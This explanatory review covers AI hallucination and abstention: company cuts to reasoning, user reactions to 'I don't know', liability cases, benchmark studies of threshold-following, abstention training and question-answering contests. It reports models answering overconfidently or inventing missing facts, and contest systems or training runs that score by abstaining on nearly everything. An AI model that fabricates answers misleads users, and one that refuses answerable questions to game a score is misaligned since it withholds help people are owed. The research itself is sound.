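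Two other changes, also meant to save time or tokens, made the complaints worse. The first was meant to delete a model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug deleted it on every later turn. The second was an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm from it. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and withdrew the instruction, which had been in use for four days.

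That case shows that a company can shorten its model's text, test the result in good faith and still miss the damage. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's cuts to thinking time were harmless, though its own tests presumably suggested they were.

### What customers pay and wait for

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that prices for the cheapest tier of models halve every 1.1 years. Du also finds that sales have spread across more companies. A standard measure of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal competitors to five.

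Du finds that reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models, so they would struggle to survive in such a market if only price mattered. Prices for the most advanced models show no steady decline, which Du attributes to the premium for reasoning. Some of that premium must reflect better models rather than longer thinking, but developers evidently expect some customers to pay a lot for a better answer.

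Usage data suggests that price competition should reduce checking mainly at the cheap end of the market. *State of AI*, a study of traffic on OpenRouter, finds that expensive models are heavily used for important work, where their cost is small compared with the value of the output. Hobbyists and high-volume software use the cheapest models. Many open models that cost almost nothing still get little use, which the study attributes partly to unreliability.

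The public evidence on delay is much weaker, consisting mostly of companies' conflicting remarks about their own users. OpenAI reported that its users preferred faster responses, while the Claude Code users who complained wanted more thought even if they had to wait. A plausible reason is that a programmer who gets bad code may lose an afternoon, whereas many questions to a free chatbot are casual. But most Claude Code users stayed on medium effort when they could have changed it with one command. They may have been satisfied or not noticed the setting. Either way, the company's default determined how much checking most of them got.

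### Would users leave a model that says "I don't know"?

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield responded in The Conversation in September 2025 to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise wrong answers. Xing accepts that a confidence threshold would reduce hallucinations but thinks it would ruin ChatGPT as a product. Xing's example, according to a summary titled *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, is a ChatGPT that abstains on 30% of questions, which could quickly frustrate users and drive them elsewhere.

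In the version that Stuff published, Xing also argues that a model that estimates its own uncertainty costs more to run than one that just guesses, because it needs more computing. Cheaper chips would lower the cost of both, but estimating uncertainty would still be more expensive. Xing concludes that the business incentives in consumer AI work against reducing hallucinations.

The 30% figure is probably too high for a general chatbot. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained more often than that on SimpleQA, but few everyday questions are as obscure as that benchmark's. People also ask chatbots to draft emails and fix code, where "I don't know" is seldom a relevant answer. A developer can choose a low threshold for casual questions.

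Still, the experiment by Nahar and colleagues suggests Xing is right about the direction. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, unexplained abstentions averaged just over 1.2. Giving a reason raised the average to 1.9 when two of the 18 replies were abstentions. When four were, it rose only to 1.4, and that smaller gain could have been due to chance.

Across all 18 replies, people who saw two explained abstentions had an average satisfaction of 3.21, compared with 3.38 for people who saw none. The difference was small and barely reached statistical significance. The system abstained at random, replacing as many correct replies as made-up ones. But the ratings imply that a made-up reply scored about 3.0, so even a system that abstained only when it was about to be wrong would have lowered the average by about 0.12 with two explained abstentions. To make up for that, users would have to find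 out later which answers had been false, and in the experiment they had no reason to.

Participants' overall ratings of the system, which included whether they intended to use it in future, depended on personality. People with a strong need for definite answers gave lower ratings to systems that abstained. They were also worse at telling correct replies from made-up ones, so the users abstention would protect most may be among the most likely to dislike it.

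Unlike these participants, people who used AVA, a World Bank tool, could switch to a rival. AVA answers questions from a library of more than 4,000 of the bank's reports. It checks its evidence before answering and returns "I don't know", with a reason, if the reports don't support an answer. In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) followed its use over five months by more than 2,200 people in 116 countries, nearly all employed outside the bank, and interviewed 20 of them.

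Most of the interviewees welcomed the abstentions. One called "I don't know" half of the answer, because it showed a gap in the research, and others took it as a sign that they should rephrase the question. Two saw the abstentions as a limitation of the system, and one of them said that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Several used AVA alongside ChatGPT or other tools and switched between them when one had no answer.

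This is the best evidence that people will accept a product that abstains, but it comes from professionals who needed sources for policy work. People who had given up on AVA were also presumably less likely to agree to an interview. The 2,259 people who registered made 3,797 queries, an average of fewer than two each, so most can't have relied on it much. The low use could be because of the abstentions, or because few people often need to search World Bank reports.

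### Who pays for a wrong answer?

Harmful mistakes, by contrast, give companies a reason to check answers. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper on AI hallucinations, gives two examples: OpenAI's Whisper invented passages in transcripts of medical conversations, and a chatbot misled an Air Canada customer.

The second case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a passenger who had bought a ticket after a death in the family. The airline's chatbot had wrongly said that passengers could claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. The conversation took place in November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to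 one that did.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. They had filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and had stood by those citations after the court questioned whether the decisions existed.

Checking is cheap even compared with these small sums. C$812 was worth about US$600, enough for some 30,000 two-answer checks at 2 cents each. A company in Air Canada's position would recover the cost of checking if it prevented one such payment in every 30,000 conversations, and would also avoid the legal fees and embarrassment.

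In both cases, however, the company or professional that relied on the software paid, and the developer of ChatGPT paid nothing. Airlines and law firms therefore have a reason to check answers themselves or buy more reliable models. This pressure affects developers only through what those customers buy and the contract terms they can negotiate, which are mostly private. Such liability gives OpenAI little reason to spend more on a free user's question about Mary Anning.

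### Would the changes have improved anyone's ranking?

Neither OpenAI's release notes nor Anthropic's account mentions a leaderboard as a reason for the company's decision. This is only weak evidence that leaderboards played no part, since a company might not admit to trying to raise its rank. A better test is whether each change would have improved the company's ranking.

| Change | Likely gain for the company | Effect on public rankings |
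|---|---|---|
| Host compresses the weights | Lower cost per token | Better on price and output speed |
| Host caps the length of replies | Frees computing capacity | No direct gain on price per token |
| Endpoint reasons less | Shorter waits | Better on time to answer and cost per task, not on price per token |
| OpenAI stops routing free users | Lower bills, less waiting | None |
| Anthropic lowers Claude Code's default | Less waiting, fewer customers hitting limits | None |

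Lowering or restoring a product's default, as in the last two rows, can't change the model's speed rank because Artificial Analysis doesn't test the free version of ChatGPT or Claude Code's default. It tests models at a stated level of effort through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. Anthropic says its changes didn't affect the API. Users' impatience and computing costs are enough to explain both decisions.

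Rankings could still matter indirectly, for example if customers learned from speed tables to expect instant answers. But people disliked waiting for websites long before anyone ranked language models, and OpenAI would have paid for the extra reasoning regardless.

The case against rankings is stronger for hosts. They sell the same models, so price and speed are among the few things that distinguish them, and a developer choosing between 26 endpoints for GLM-5.3 is likely to consult a ranking table. But compression, the saving that most clearly improves a host's position in that table, did little measurable harm. The length caps did far more harm, and they don't lower the listed price. Because hosts charge by the token, a host that caps replies also loses revenue on the longest ones.

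The Endpoint Accuracy Index may eventually provide a cleaner test. Before August 2026, a host that sacrificed accuracy was unlikely to be exposed by a public comparison. Now the shortfall appears on the same website as its price. If hosts respond to rankings, the worst endpoints should improve. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was in both the August and November editions, and five of its 16 endpoints were still below the reference in November. Three months may be too short for most hosts to have reacted.

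## Can models abstain well when the score rewards it?

A leaderboard that penalised wrong answers would reward developers whose models abstain at the right times, but developers may not know how to build such models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) divides abstaining well into three abilities: treating "I don't know" as an available reply, estimating the chance of being right, and comparing that estimate with the threshold for answering.

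A model that gives the wrong year for Mary Anning's death on a test with a 75% threshold may lack any one of these three abilities. It may never abstain on short factual questions, it may be 95% sure of the wrong year, or it may be only 60% sure and answer anyway. A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model has all three abilities, because a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would need only the first.

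### Questions that have no answer

The simplest case for abstaining is a question that nobody could answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathers 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions, mixed with ordinary ones that a model should answer. It describes six kinds of unanswerable question. The question about the dog is adapted from the paper, and the other examples are illustrations.

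| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | How many fossils did Mary Anning find in her life? |
| False premise | Which university gave Mary Anning her doctorate? |
| Answer may have changed since training | Who is the prime minister of Japan? |
| Subjective | Is it wrong to lie to spare someone's feelings? |
| Missing context | The vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much should I give my dog? |
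| Unclear intent | When does the match start? |

Seventeen of the datasets already existed. Kirichenko and colleagues made the other three by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, so a problem might read only "How many loaves does the baker have left?"

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. Its verdicts matched human labels on about 88% of a sample, so about one in eight may be wrong. The definition of abstention includes caveats and partial answers, so some hedged replies count as abstentions.

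The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model could get 100% by abstaining on everything, but the 20 models tested abstained too rarely. When they did abstain, they were usually right to. Results ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical ones. Size made almost no difference. Averaged over all the datasets, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained about as well as the 8-billion-parameter one.

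The models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts. They often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when they had expressed doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy but generally made them abstain even less.

The models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The result about reasoning has some newer support from BullshitBench, which in effect tests how models handle false premises. GPT-5.5 Pro did worse on it than GPT-5.5.

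AbstentionBench attaches no penalty to a mistake, so it can't show whether a model adjusts to the stakes.

### Frontier models given a threshold

Kalai and colleagues did test that in the open-rubric version of their SimpleQA experiment. The four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. These are their scores per 100 questions without the two-answer check. A model that always abstained would score zero in every column.

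| Model | 50% threshold (*L* = 1) | 75% threshold (*L* = 3) | 90% threshold (*L* = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | −5 | −150 |
| GPT-5 | 18 | −31 | −134 |
| Grok 4 | 22 | −17 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | −20 | −101 |

A model scores below zero when the share of its attempted answers that are right is below the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro scored −150 at a 90% threshold, so it must have answered at least 17 of every 100 questions wrongly, even though the prompt told it to abstain unless it was 90% sure. It got 71% right when told to guess, so if it could have identified its right answers and given only those, it would have scored about 71 at every penalty.

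Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. Overconfidence probably explains part of the result, but a model that estimates its chances fairly well could get the same scores if it doesn't act on its estimates. Research that Moon cites suggests models can also be too cautious. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models abstained more as the threshold in their instructions rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%.

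### Moon's tests of small open models

Moon, an independent researcher, designed experiments to test the three abilities separately in four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The developers published copies of their models from different stages of training, and Moon used 12 of these, three from each family.

Moon took the questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of short factual questions. Using Kalai and colleagues' wording, Moon told the model how much credit an abstention earns and instructed it to abstain below a given probability. In a second version, Moon also told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on the same 500 questions. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 are larger models that Moon tested for comparison.

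| Model | "I abstain" line | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | No | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of the 12 | Yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | No | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a 75% threshold, the extra line raised average abstention in the 12 small models from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, although a model that followed the rule would abstain more at the higher threshold.

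The small models already abstained 93% of the time at the lowest threshold, so their abstention could not rise much. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 could have abstained much more, but their rate rose by only about 3 points.

Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At the 75% threshold, abstention was 24% when Moon stated the rule as points lost for mistakes, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases of it. An instruction to say "I don't know" when the model didn't know, with no threshold, produced 55% abstention. An abstention rate measured with only one wording would therefore mostly reflect that wording for these models.

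### The consistency check

A model's estimate of its chance of being right is hidden, but some patterns of answers are impossible if the model answers only when that estimate is above the threshold. Suppose it is asked when Mary Anning died, and it declines at a 50% threshold but answers at a 90% threshold. Under that rule, its estimate would have to be both below 50% and above 90%.

Moon asked each question at five thresholds from 50% to 99% and looked for such reversals. Without the "I abstain" line, they occurred on 13.5% of questions on average, ranging from 1.4% to 40.1% across models. The three OLMo 3 versions had the highest rates, at 30–40% each. Some of the reversals may be noise, and stating a different threshold might itself change how sure the model is, but neither explanation would make the model safer to rely on.

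Reversals fell to 2.0% on average with the line, mainly because the models abstained on nearly everything. A model that always abstains passes the consistency check perfectly, so passing it doesn't show that a model follows the threshold.

### Can the models estimate and compare?

Moon tested the comparison alone by giving the models the estimate. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%". Moon then gave the model the threshold and asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. With an estimate of 80%, a model should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%.

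Moon scored this from 0 (the model ignores the threshold) to 1 (it always switches when it should). The 12 small models averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt described an unnamed quiz question instead of a real one, so some could partly do the comparison but mostly didn't when they could see their own answer. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave their own view of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so their scores don't only reflect how well they compare two numbers.

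Qwen3-14B did much better, at 0.46, and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But both barely changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions. They could use a probability they were given, but apparently didn't estimate their own and apply the threshold to it.

The models could partly distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its own answer was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "true". Right answers got a higher probability than wrong ones 66–83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking the models to state a percentage worked less well. The OLMo and Tulu models stated at least 90% confidence in 84% or more of their answers, although none of the 12 small models got more than 61% right when told to guess.

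### Moving the threshold outside the model

If a model has useful information about its chances of being right but doesn't apply the threshold, a separate program can apply it. Moon had each model answer every question and then judge its answer true or false. The program took the probability the model gave to "true" and corrected it using questions with known answers. For example, if only 60% of answers were right when the model gave "true" a probability of about 90%, the program would treat 90% as 60%. It then submitted the answer only if the corrected probability was above the threshold.

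The correction is essential. At a 75% threshold, the uncorrected figures led to a score of about −40 per 100 questions. With the correction, the average results for the 12 small models were as follows, converted to points per 100 questions:

| Threshold | Answered with "I abstain" line | Score | Answered with external threshold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 5 | 46% | 18 |
| 75% | 9% | 3 | 17% | 5 |
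| 90% | 8% | −5 | 4% | 1 |

The models now answer a smaller share of questions as the threshold rises, which the method guarantees. The external threshold clearly scores better at 50%. The difference at 75% could be due to chance, and at 90% it comes from a handful of questions. A system that gave only the right answers and abstained on the rest would score about 47 at every threshold, so the models still judge their own answers poorly.

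These results also came from favourable conditions, because Moon calculated the correction from the same set of questions as the test, though never from the question being scored. When Moon calculated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program answered 29% of the questions at a 75% threshold. It scored worse than always abstaining and about 28 points per 100 worse than the "I abstain" line. A correction calculated on PopQA was too cautious for TriviaQA, but this hurt the score less, and at a 50% threshold the program still beat the line by about 21 points.

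This is probably because PopQA includes many obscure subjects. At the same level of confidence, a model may be right 80% of the time about well-known facts but much less often about obscure ones. The same problem would affect a general chatbot, whose users may ask about anything. A company with a narrower product could grade the model's answers to a sample of its customers' questions and recalculate the correction. For OLMo 3, a correction based on 100 graded answers did not beat always abstaining at a 75% threshold, but one based on 200 did.

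### How much do small models tell us about large ones?

Frontier models probably wouldn't show effects of the same size as Moon's. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more as the threshold rose. Moon ran the released version of each small model on a similar test, SimpleQA Verified, and none abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%. At 75%, the small models scored between −36 and −247 per 100 questions, compared with −5 to −31 for the frontier models. The two experiments used different graders, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

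Size also seems to help within model families. In three families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability. OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters scored 33 per 100 on Moon's main questions at a 75% threshold, well above the score for always abstaining, but its abstention rate barely changed as the threshold rose.

Moon's methods should carry over better than the numbers. Kalai and colleagues report average abstention rates and scores, which don't show whether a frontier model sometimes abstains at 50% and then answers the same question at 90%. A tester can easily check this with replies they already have.

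A tester also needs a reliable way to recognise an abstention. Most of the small models seldom opened a reply by saying "I don't know" outright, and instead abstained by not committing to an answer. A program that searched first sentences for phrases like "not sure" therefore missed nearly all the abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon's main grader, a language model, agreed with checked labels on 97% of a random sample. The choice between these two graders could easily change the models' ranking on a leaderboard that credited abstention.

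### Adding an "Unknown" option

Multiple-choice tests could offer abstention as an option, but adding it may change how models answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small commercial models from 2026 on two sets of logic problems, FLD and the easier FOLIO. Each problem asks whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises, and all of them had a definite answer. The models were tested first with only those two options, then with "Unknown" as a third.

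| Model | Problems | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with it | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

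On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions made little difference.

Ling and colleagues conclude that much of this abstention imitates the surface pattern of doubt without reflecting real uncertainty. When they removed the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on. But these were true-or-false questions, so random guessing would get about 50% right. A model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would get about 67%, so most of the doubt could have been genuine. At a 75% threshold, abstaining on all of these questions would have scored better than answering them all.

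The random words are also inconclusive. One model wrote that it was choosing "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, which suggests that it used the word to abstain because it had no other way to do so.

The models' written reasoning provides better evidence. Ling and colleagues used a separate program to read it and found that in 40.6% of the abstentions, the reasoning had already reached the right answer. When asked why they had abstained, the models nearly always replied that the problem had no answer. In a logic problem, "Unknown" can mean that the premises don't settle the question, so many of these replies may have been mistakes about logic rather than admissions of doubt. A test that offered "I don't know" separately from "the premises don't settle it" would distinguish the two. Ling and colleagues also report that the effect is weaker in larger models.

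### Training a model to abstain

Developers could also build the penalty into training by using the score from Kalai and colleagues' tests as the reward. A right answer would get 1 point, an abstention 0 and, if the threshold is 75%, a wrong answer −3. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same question several times. Training then makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

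Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gives three correct answers, gives three wrong answers and abstains twice. Its average reward is (3 − 9) / 8, or −0.75.

| Reply | Attempts | Reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 1 | +1.75 |
| Wrong | 3 | −3 | −2.25 |
| Abstains | 2 | 0 | +0.75 |

Training strengthens both the right answers and the abstentions. The six answers together score 1.5 points below average, so training favours abstaining overall, which is correct for a model that is right half the time. If five of the six answers had been right, the average score would have been 0.25 and training would have weakened the abstentions. With accuracy-only rewards, training would weaken abstentions in both cases, by the same amount as wrong answers.

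This method can also teach a model to abstain on everything. Early in training, a model that is right half the time and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones scores higher by always abstaining. Once all eight attempts at a question are abstentions, they all earn zero and none is above average, so training has nothing to strengthen, even on questions the model could answer. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues (2026) showing that this kind of reinforcement learning can collapse into constant abstention.

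Ravikumar lists four groups that have trained models with such three-way rewards. One group, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), trained a separate model for each penalty. According to Moon, these models beat an external threshold when the penalty was high, but a single model that read the penalty in the prompt responded only weakly to it. Moon also reports that in work by Wu and colleagues (2025), reinforcement learning left a model insensitive to the threshold in its prompt. A developer would therefore find it easier to train a model for a leaderboard with one fixed penalty than for open rubrics with several.

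### Learning from examples

Moon used a simpler method, training OLMo 3 on about 2,300 trivia questions, each paired with the desired reply. That reply was an answer if the model's corrected chance of being right was above a given threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. The thresholds were 50% and 90%.

At thresholds it had seen, the model behaved roughly as intended, answering 31% of the test questions at the 50% threshold and none at the 90% threshold. But at the 30% threshold, where it should have answered the most, it answered only 17%. At the 75% threshold, it answered 1% and scored no better than if it had abstained on every question.

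A second version, trained on four thresholds, gave more sensible results. It answered 64% of questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, with almost no reversals. At 40% and 60%, which were not used in training, it also scored better than always abstaining would have, but at 75% it still did not beat that baseline.

Both versions depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. At a 75% threshold, both answered more than 90% of the questions when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. Developers couldn't put such a model in a product, because users often ask for short replies.

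The training didn't reduce OLMo 3's knowledge, since the first version was as accurate as before when told to guess. It may have other side effects, because Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found that abstaining out of ignorance and refusing for safety share an internal component in a small model.

Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better. After the two-threshold training, its score at a 75% threshold rose from −5 to 9 points per 100, even though the training had not included that threshold. Moon also trained it to state its confidence more accurately and had a separate program apply the threshold, which gave a score of 7. Both results come from a single training run and 500 questions. Training for accurate confidence failed on OLMo 3, where two of three runs produced a model that reported 29% confidence in almost every answer.

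Where confidence training works, it suits companies with many kinds of customers. A company could use the same model to answer casual questions at a 30% confidence threshold and medical ones at 95%, changing only that number in the software around the model.

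## What happened in earlier contests and exams that penalised wrong answers?

Organisers of question-answering contests gave credit for abstaining long before ChatGPT. These contests are a useful test of whether a new score changes what people build, because many entrants publish papers explaining how they tried to win.

### Partial credit and missing answers

Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, proposed a score called c@1, which European question-answering contests adopted. It gives each unanswered question partial credit equal to the system's overall accuracy. If a system gets *r* of *n* questions right and leaves *u* unanswered,

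c@1 = (*r* + *u* × *r*/*n*) / *n*.

A system that answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right scores 0.50, the same as its accuracy. If it gets the same 50 right but leaves 20 of the others blank, it scores (50 + 20 × 0.5) / 100, or 0.60. A system that leaves everything blank scores zero.

Answering one blank question raises c@1 on average if the answer's chance of being right is above *r* / (*n* + *u* − 1). That threshold is 42% for the system with 50 right and 20 blank, but 17% for one with 20 right and 20 blank. Weaker systems therefore have more reason to guess, as they do under the F1 score on SimpleQA Verified.

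SQuAD is a reading test in which systems look for the answer to a question in a paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced version 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to look like answerable ones. A strong system that scored 86% on the old version scored 66% on the new one, where abstaining on every question would have scored about 50%.

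Abstaining earns full marks on an unanswerable question and zero on an answerable one, while any answer to an unanswerable question earns zero. A system should therefore answer when its answer is more likely to be right than the paragraph is to lack one, so the confidence it needs varies by question. If it is sure the paragraph contains the answer, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth making. Any competitive entrant had to build a way to abstain, and by the end of 2019 the leading systems outscored the human baseline. But the systems learned to notice when an answer was missing, which is only one of the reasons a model might need to say "I don't know".

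### Meta's 2024 contest

The closest precedent for a leaderboard that penalises wrong answers is the KDD Cup, an annual contest attached to a data-mining conference. Meta ran it in 2024 and 2025 with a benchmark called CRAG. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which has 4,409 questions about finance, sport, music, films and general knowledge. A right answer scored 1, a missing answer 0 and a wrong one −1, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. Human graders could also give half a point for a useful answer with minor errors. An answer that could earn at most half a point was worth giving only if its chance of earning it was above 67%.

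The contest had three tasks, which differed in the web pages and databases that entrants could search. More than 2,000 people took part, according to AIcrowd's *Meta CRAG Challenge 2024 Winners Announcement*. The organisers graded entries automatically, then graded the top 15 teams by hand and gave more weight to the kinds of question that real users ask most. AIcrowd's *Final Evaluation Process & Team Scores* lists the team db3 first on all three tasks, with 28.4, 42.7 and 47.8 points out of 100.

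The team came from Peking University. Xia, Chen and Gao (2024), in *Winning Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 24*, write that they first just told their model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, to reply "i don't know" when unsure. It made fewer mistakes, but it also withheld answers that it would otherwise have got right. So they had the model attempt the training questions and retrained it on these replies:

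| Result on the training question | Reply the model learned to give |
|---|---|
| Right | The correct answer |
| Wrong, though the retrieved text contained the answer | The correct answer |
| Wrong, and the retrieved text didn't contain it | "i don't know" |
| The question had a false premise | "invalid question" |

On the two tasks with databases, the system tried the databases first and used its answer from the web pages only if the database answer was "i don't know". The system therefore also used abstention to decide when to switch sources.

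The runner-up on those two tasks, a team called APEX, didn't retrain its model. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024*, describe a fixed rule that replaced some answers with "I don't know". It covered questions that needed calculations, such as averages, and fast-changing topics for which the system had no live data. They also changed the prompt, telling the model to reason step by step and showing it examples of questions with false premises. These are their results on the second task with and without the prompt changes:

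| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without | 52.1% | 26.6% | 21.4% | 25.5 |
| With | 46.8% | 15.5% | 37.7% | 31.2 |

About a third of the extra abstentions replaced right answers, so accuracy fell by 5 points while the score rose by nearly 6. The team would have ranked higher on an accuracy leaderboard with the original prompt. Kalai and colleagues had no documented case of a developer choosing the version that guesses, but here a team made the opposite choice and kept the less accurate version under a score that rewarded it.

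Other successful entrants also worked on abstention. *Winner Spotlight Series*, a profile by AIcrowd, says the runner-up on the first task prompted its model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. *Honest AI* (2024) describes a team that fine-tuned small models to give the same answer and won a prize for questions with false premises. *KERAG* (2025) reports that the 2024 winners answered 40–65% of questions correctly and about 20% incorrectly, so they abstained on roughly 15–40%.

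The winners' scores weren't due to abstention alone, because the winners also improved their search. But search could also lower a score. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to say "I don't know" when unsure. From memory, it got 33.5% of questions right and 13.5% wrong. Giving it up to five web pages per question mostly turned abstentions into mistakes. It then got 35.9% right and 28.2% wrong, so its score fell from 20.0 to 7.7.

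They also tested five commercial products, whose makers presumably weren't trying to win this contest. ChatGPT Plus abstained on 2% of questions and gave a perfect or acceptable answer to 73%. Meta's own assistant for smart glasses abstained on 22% and gave a perfect or acceptable answer to 62%. ChatGPT was also wrong more often, so both scored about 41.

### The 2025 contest

For 2025, Meta changed the questions to ones about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses, and kept the same scoring for single questions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CRAG-MM*, report these results:

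| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B with simple search | 35.3% | 43.9% | 20.8% | −8.6 |
| Winning team, same base model | 29.3% | 9.6% | 61.2% | 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 45.7% | 48.5% | 5.8% | −2.8 |
| Gemini | 58.2% | 38.7% | 3.1% | 19.5 |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 32.2 |

The winning team's results come from a private set of questions and the others from a public one, so small differences mean little. But the winning system was wrong less than a quarter as often as the simple system built on the same model, and right slightly less often. It tied with Gemini, which was right twice as often. Someone wearing the glasses might well prefer Gemini, and Wang and colleagues list the winner's low accuracy and frequent abstention as things to improve.

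The contest also had a task with conversations of two to six questions. To imitate a user who gives up, a conversation ended after any two wrong answers or abstentions in a row, and the remaining questions scored zero. This rule makes guessing more attractive. Suppose a system has just failed once and would earn *V* more points on average if the conversation continued. Abstaining now earns nothing, while answering earns *p*(1 + *V*) − (1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the chance of being correct. Answering is better if *p* is above 1 / (2 + *V*), which is 33% if *V* is one point. The winning team's missing rate was lower in this task, at 40%, but that includes the questions after a conversation ended. The questions were also easier, so the rule may not explain the difference.

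The Peking University team returned, this time with colleagues from Huawei, and finished second in Tasks 1 and 2 and first in Task 3. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* that because the contest penalised wrong answers, "we have to train the model to output 'I don't know'" on hard questions. One of their methods was reinforcement learning with a reward of *k* for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. When *k* is 1, the reward is the same as the contest score.

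The score also rewarded checking, but the time limit restricted it. Xia and colleagues had several versions of their model answer each question and chose the answer most of them supported. This improved their results but took several rounds of computation, and many strategies that worked on their own machines failed in the contest. In 2024, when each question had a 30-second limit, the APEX team gave up on agents partly for lack of time, according to a poster by Luo, Ouyang and colleagues. Some checking did fit within the limits. The system described in *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG*, which puts truthfulness ahead of completeness, came third in 2025, according to ADM+S's *Award winning tech enhances information retrieval in wearable AI devices*.

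### Winning by saying nothing

The penalty also made it easy for a useless system to get a respectable score. One non-final contest leaderboard on AIcrowd lists nine entries. The leader abstained on 98.5% of questions and got the other 1.5% right. Three entries that abstained on everything tied for fourth, ahead of three that tried to answer more questions and scored below zero. In the 2025 contest, *EURECOM participation @CRAG-MM 2025 challenge* (2025) reports 39th place on the conversation task with a score of −0.081, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have ranked at least that high.

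Ouyang and colleagues, who did well under the rule, complain that its settings lack justification and that a system can earn a satisfactory score by abstaining on everything. Their criticism is fair for the middle of the table but matters much less at the top. The 2024 winner scored up to 47.8, which requires getting nearly half of the (weighted) questions right.

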